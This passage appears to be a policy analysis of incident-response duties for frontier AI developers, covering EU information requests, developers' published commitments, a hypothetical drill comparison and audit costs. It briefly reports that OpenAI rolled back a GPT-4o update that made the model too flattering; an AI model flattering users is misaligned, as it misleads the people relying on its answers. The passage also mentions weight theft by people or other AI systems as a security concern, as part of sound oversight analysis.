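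The Commission sent its first information requests that month. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and training methods. However, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes a Euractiv report, only selected developers received the security questions, and more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. In October, the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

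Nemko Digital says the security questions cover protection against theft by people or other AI systems, physical safeguards, access for outside evaluators, and what developers did about the evaluators' recommendations. These questions are mostly about prevention, and none of the accounts mentions one about restoring altered weights or dealing with a stolen copy. The question about recommendations comes closest to calling for evidence of performance, since a developer can answer it with a list of completed repairs.

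A request for information is not a finding that a company did anything wrong, and the answers will be the companies' own statements. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing models so that it does not have to rely on those statements alone. But to judge how a company responds to an incident, officials would have to watch a drill or obtain the company's records, which their power to demand documents probably covers.

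### What developers have promised

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, is firmer about protecting weights than about responding to a compromise. It lists encryption of the weights, access limits based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. It also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months.

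xAI commits to investigating the causes and effects of incidents and to acting "if necessary". It says it "may" revoke the accounts involved, shut down a system temporarily and review the event afterward. An auditor could hardly find that xAI had broken such a promise. The incident section does not mention restoring altered weights or tracing stolen ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' incident practices in late 2025. It found no published framework from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. California's framework requirement took effect after that comparison, so these companies may have promised more since. The table combines the institute's findings with xAI's newer framework and two items about Anthropic described earlier.

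| Developer | Commitment or claimed ability | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Formal response plans, on-call staff, worldwide rollback of a model | One rollback, after a faulty update |
| Anthropic | Exercises that include a security incident involving weights; notice to the US government when a model needs stronger protection | A three-day rollback in training, after faulty training tasks |
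| Google DeepMind | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety | None in the comparison |
| Meta | Shares threat information with other developers | None in the comparison |
| xAI | Investigation, with optional shutdown and review | None in the incident section |
| Z.ai | Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, a named incident commander and staff on duty at all hours | A successful rollback test and a live drill within the past year, both self-reported |

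Meta's entry refers to an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreement covers threats such as unauthorized access to frontier models, but the institute found the details of its use unclear.

OpenAI told the institute in a survey answer that it can "rapidly roll back model deployments globally" and restrict functions such as tool use. It had rolled back an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. This is evidence that OpenAI can replace a model for its customers, but it was easier than recovering from sabotage because nobody had attacked the backups and engineers did not have to work out which earlier version was clean. OpenAI also did not say in its answer how many hours a rollback takes.

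Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave the most specific answer, and an auditor could test its 12-hour limit. However, Z.ai does not say how long its own test took, and the comparison lists no outside check.

### Two developers with the same documents

Alder and Birch are hypothetical developers with equally complete documents. Both have a response plan, a named incident commander, signed hash records and encrypted offline backups, and both aim to give customers a clean model within 12 hours of discovering sabotage. Alder did this in 9 hours in a drill, while Birch has never tried it. Neither developer's framework includes a commitment to run a drill.

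| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan covers every required topic | Yes | Yes |
| Target for restoring a clean model | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Measured time | 9 hours | None |
| Result of a documents-only audit | Substantial compliance | Substantial compliance |
| Result of a performance test | Target met once | Not demonstrated |

A regulator who relies on the documents-only audit cannot tell the two companies apart. The performance test distinguishes them, but it does not show that Birch is less capable than Alder. A fair auditor would record "not demonstrated", give Birch perhaps 60 days to hold a drill with the auditor present, and treat a refusal as a failure.

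Alder's result may also depend on when its staff began. Suppose they started at 10:00 on a Tuesday, when every key holder was in the office. They spent two hours gathering enough key holders to decrypt the backup, one hour copying the model and checking its hash, two hours setting up clean servers and four hours testing the model's behavior, for a total of nine hours. If gathering the key holders at 2 a.m. on a Sunday takes six hours, the total rises to 13 hours and Alder misses its target.

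Passing one drill is weak evidence that a developer can reliably meet the target, because a developer that would meet it in only half of its attempts still has a 50% chance of passing. Its chance of passing four drills in a row is about 6%, if the attempts are independent.

The auditor can make the drill harder to game by choosing the date and preparing the files. For example, the auditor could secretly alter the two newest of five checkpoints, then put all five on an isolated machine. A team that loads the newest file would finish early but restore a sabotaged model. The auditor should count the team's recovery time only if the team picks a clean copy and can explain how it knows the copy is clean.

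A developer that sets its own target can set an easy one. Birch could change its target to 72 hours and pass without improving anything, so the audit report should give the measured time along with the verdict.

A restoration drill provides almost no evidence of how well a developer would respond to theft. To test that response, the auditor could time the night shift as it cuts a server's connection, lists the copies that a stolen account could reach, and drafts the first notice to the government.

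### Paperwork and the cost to smaller firms

A duty to prepare can easily become a duty to produce documents, because documents are easier to demand and inspect than skills. Writing them often takes time from people who would otherwise be fixing security flaws. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often, and their sample audit plan sets aside 80 days for incident response alone. At an assumed $3,000 a day, that would cost $240,000, which is about 0.05% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year but 4.8% for one with $5 million.

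Size thresholds largely resolve the concern about small firms, since both texts require audits only for large developers. But a frontier developer with $40 million in revenue would be exempt under both, even if the theft of its model would be as dangerous as the theft of a larger rival's.

Performance tests are the best way to address the complaint about paperwork. If a drill takes twelve people nine hours at $200 an hour each, the staff time costs $21,600, less than a tenth of the cost of the 80-day audit. Preparation and computing would add to this. The developer could then file a two-page report on what it restored, how long it took and what went wrong, which would be more useful to a regulator than a 50-page plan. However, staff may practice for the test rather than for a real incident.

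Confidential filing addresses the concern that an honest audit report would show attackers where a developer is weak. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, much as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed organizations' reports. Both texts also let developers impose security rules on their examiners. These measures do not make an audit cheaper, and they leave the public to rely on a summary and a redacted copy.

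Large developers can more reasonably complain about duplication. A very large developer subject to both texts could face four reviews a year: an Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and two adequacy assessments. Illinois could reduce this by accepting the federal audit in place of its own. Examiners could also share the results of one witnessed drill instead of each asking for a new set of documents.

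The objection about paperwork is a good argument against audits that only review documents, but a weak one against testing. Lawmakers could require large developers to write shorter plans and hold one witnessed restoration drill a year. They could exempt smaller frontier developers from the audit but still require the drill and a short confidential report of the result.
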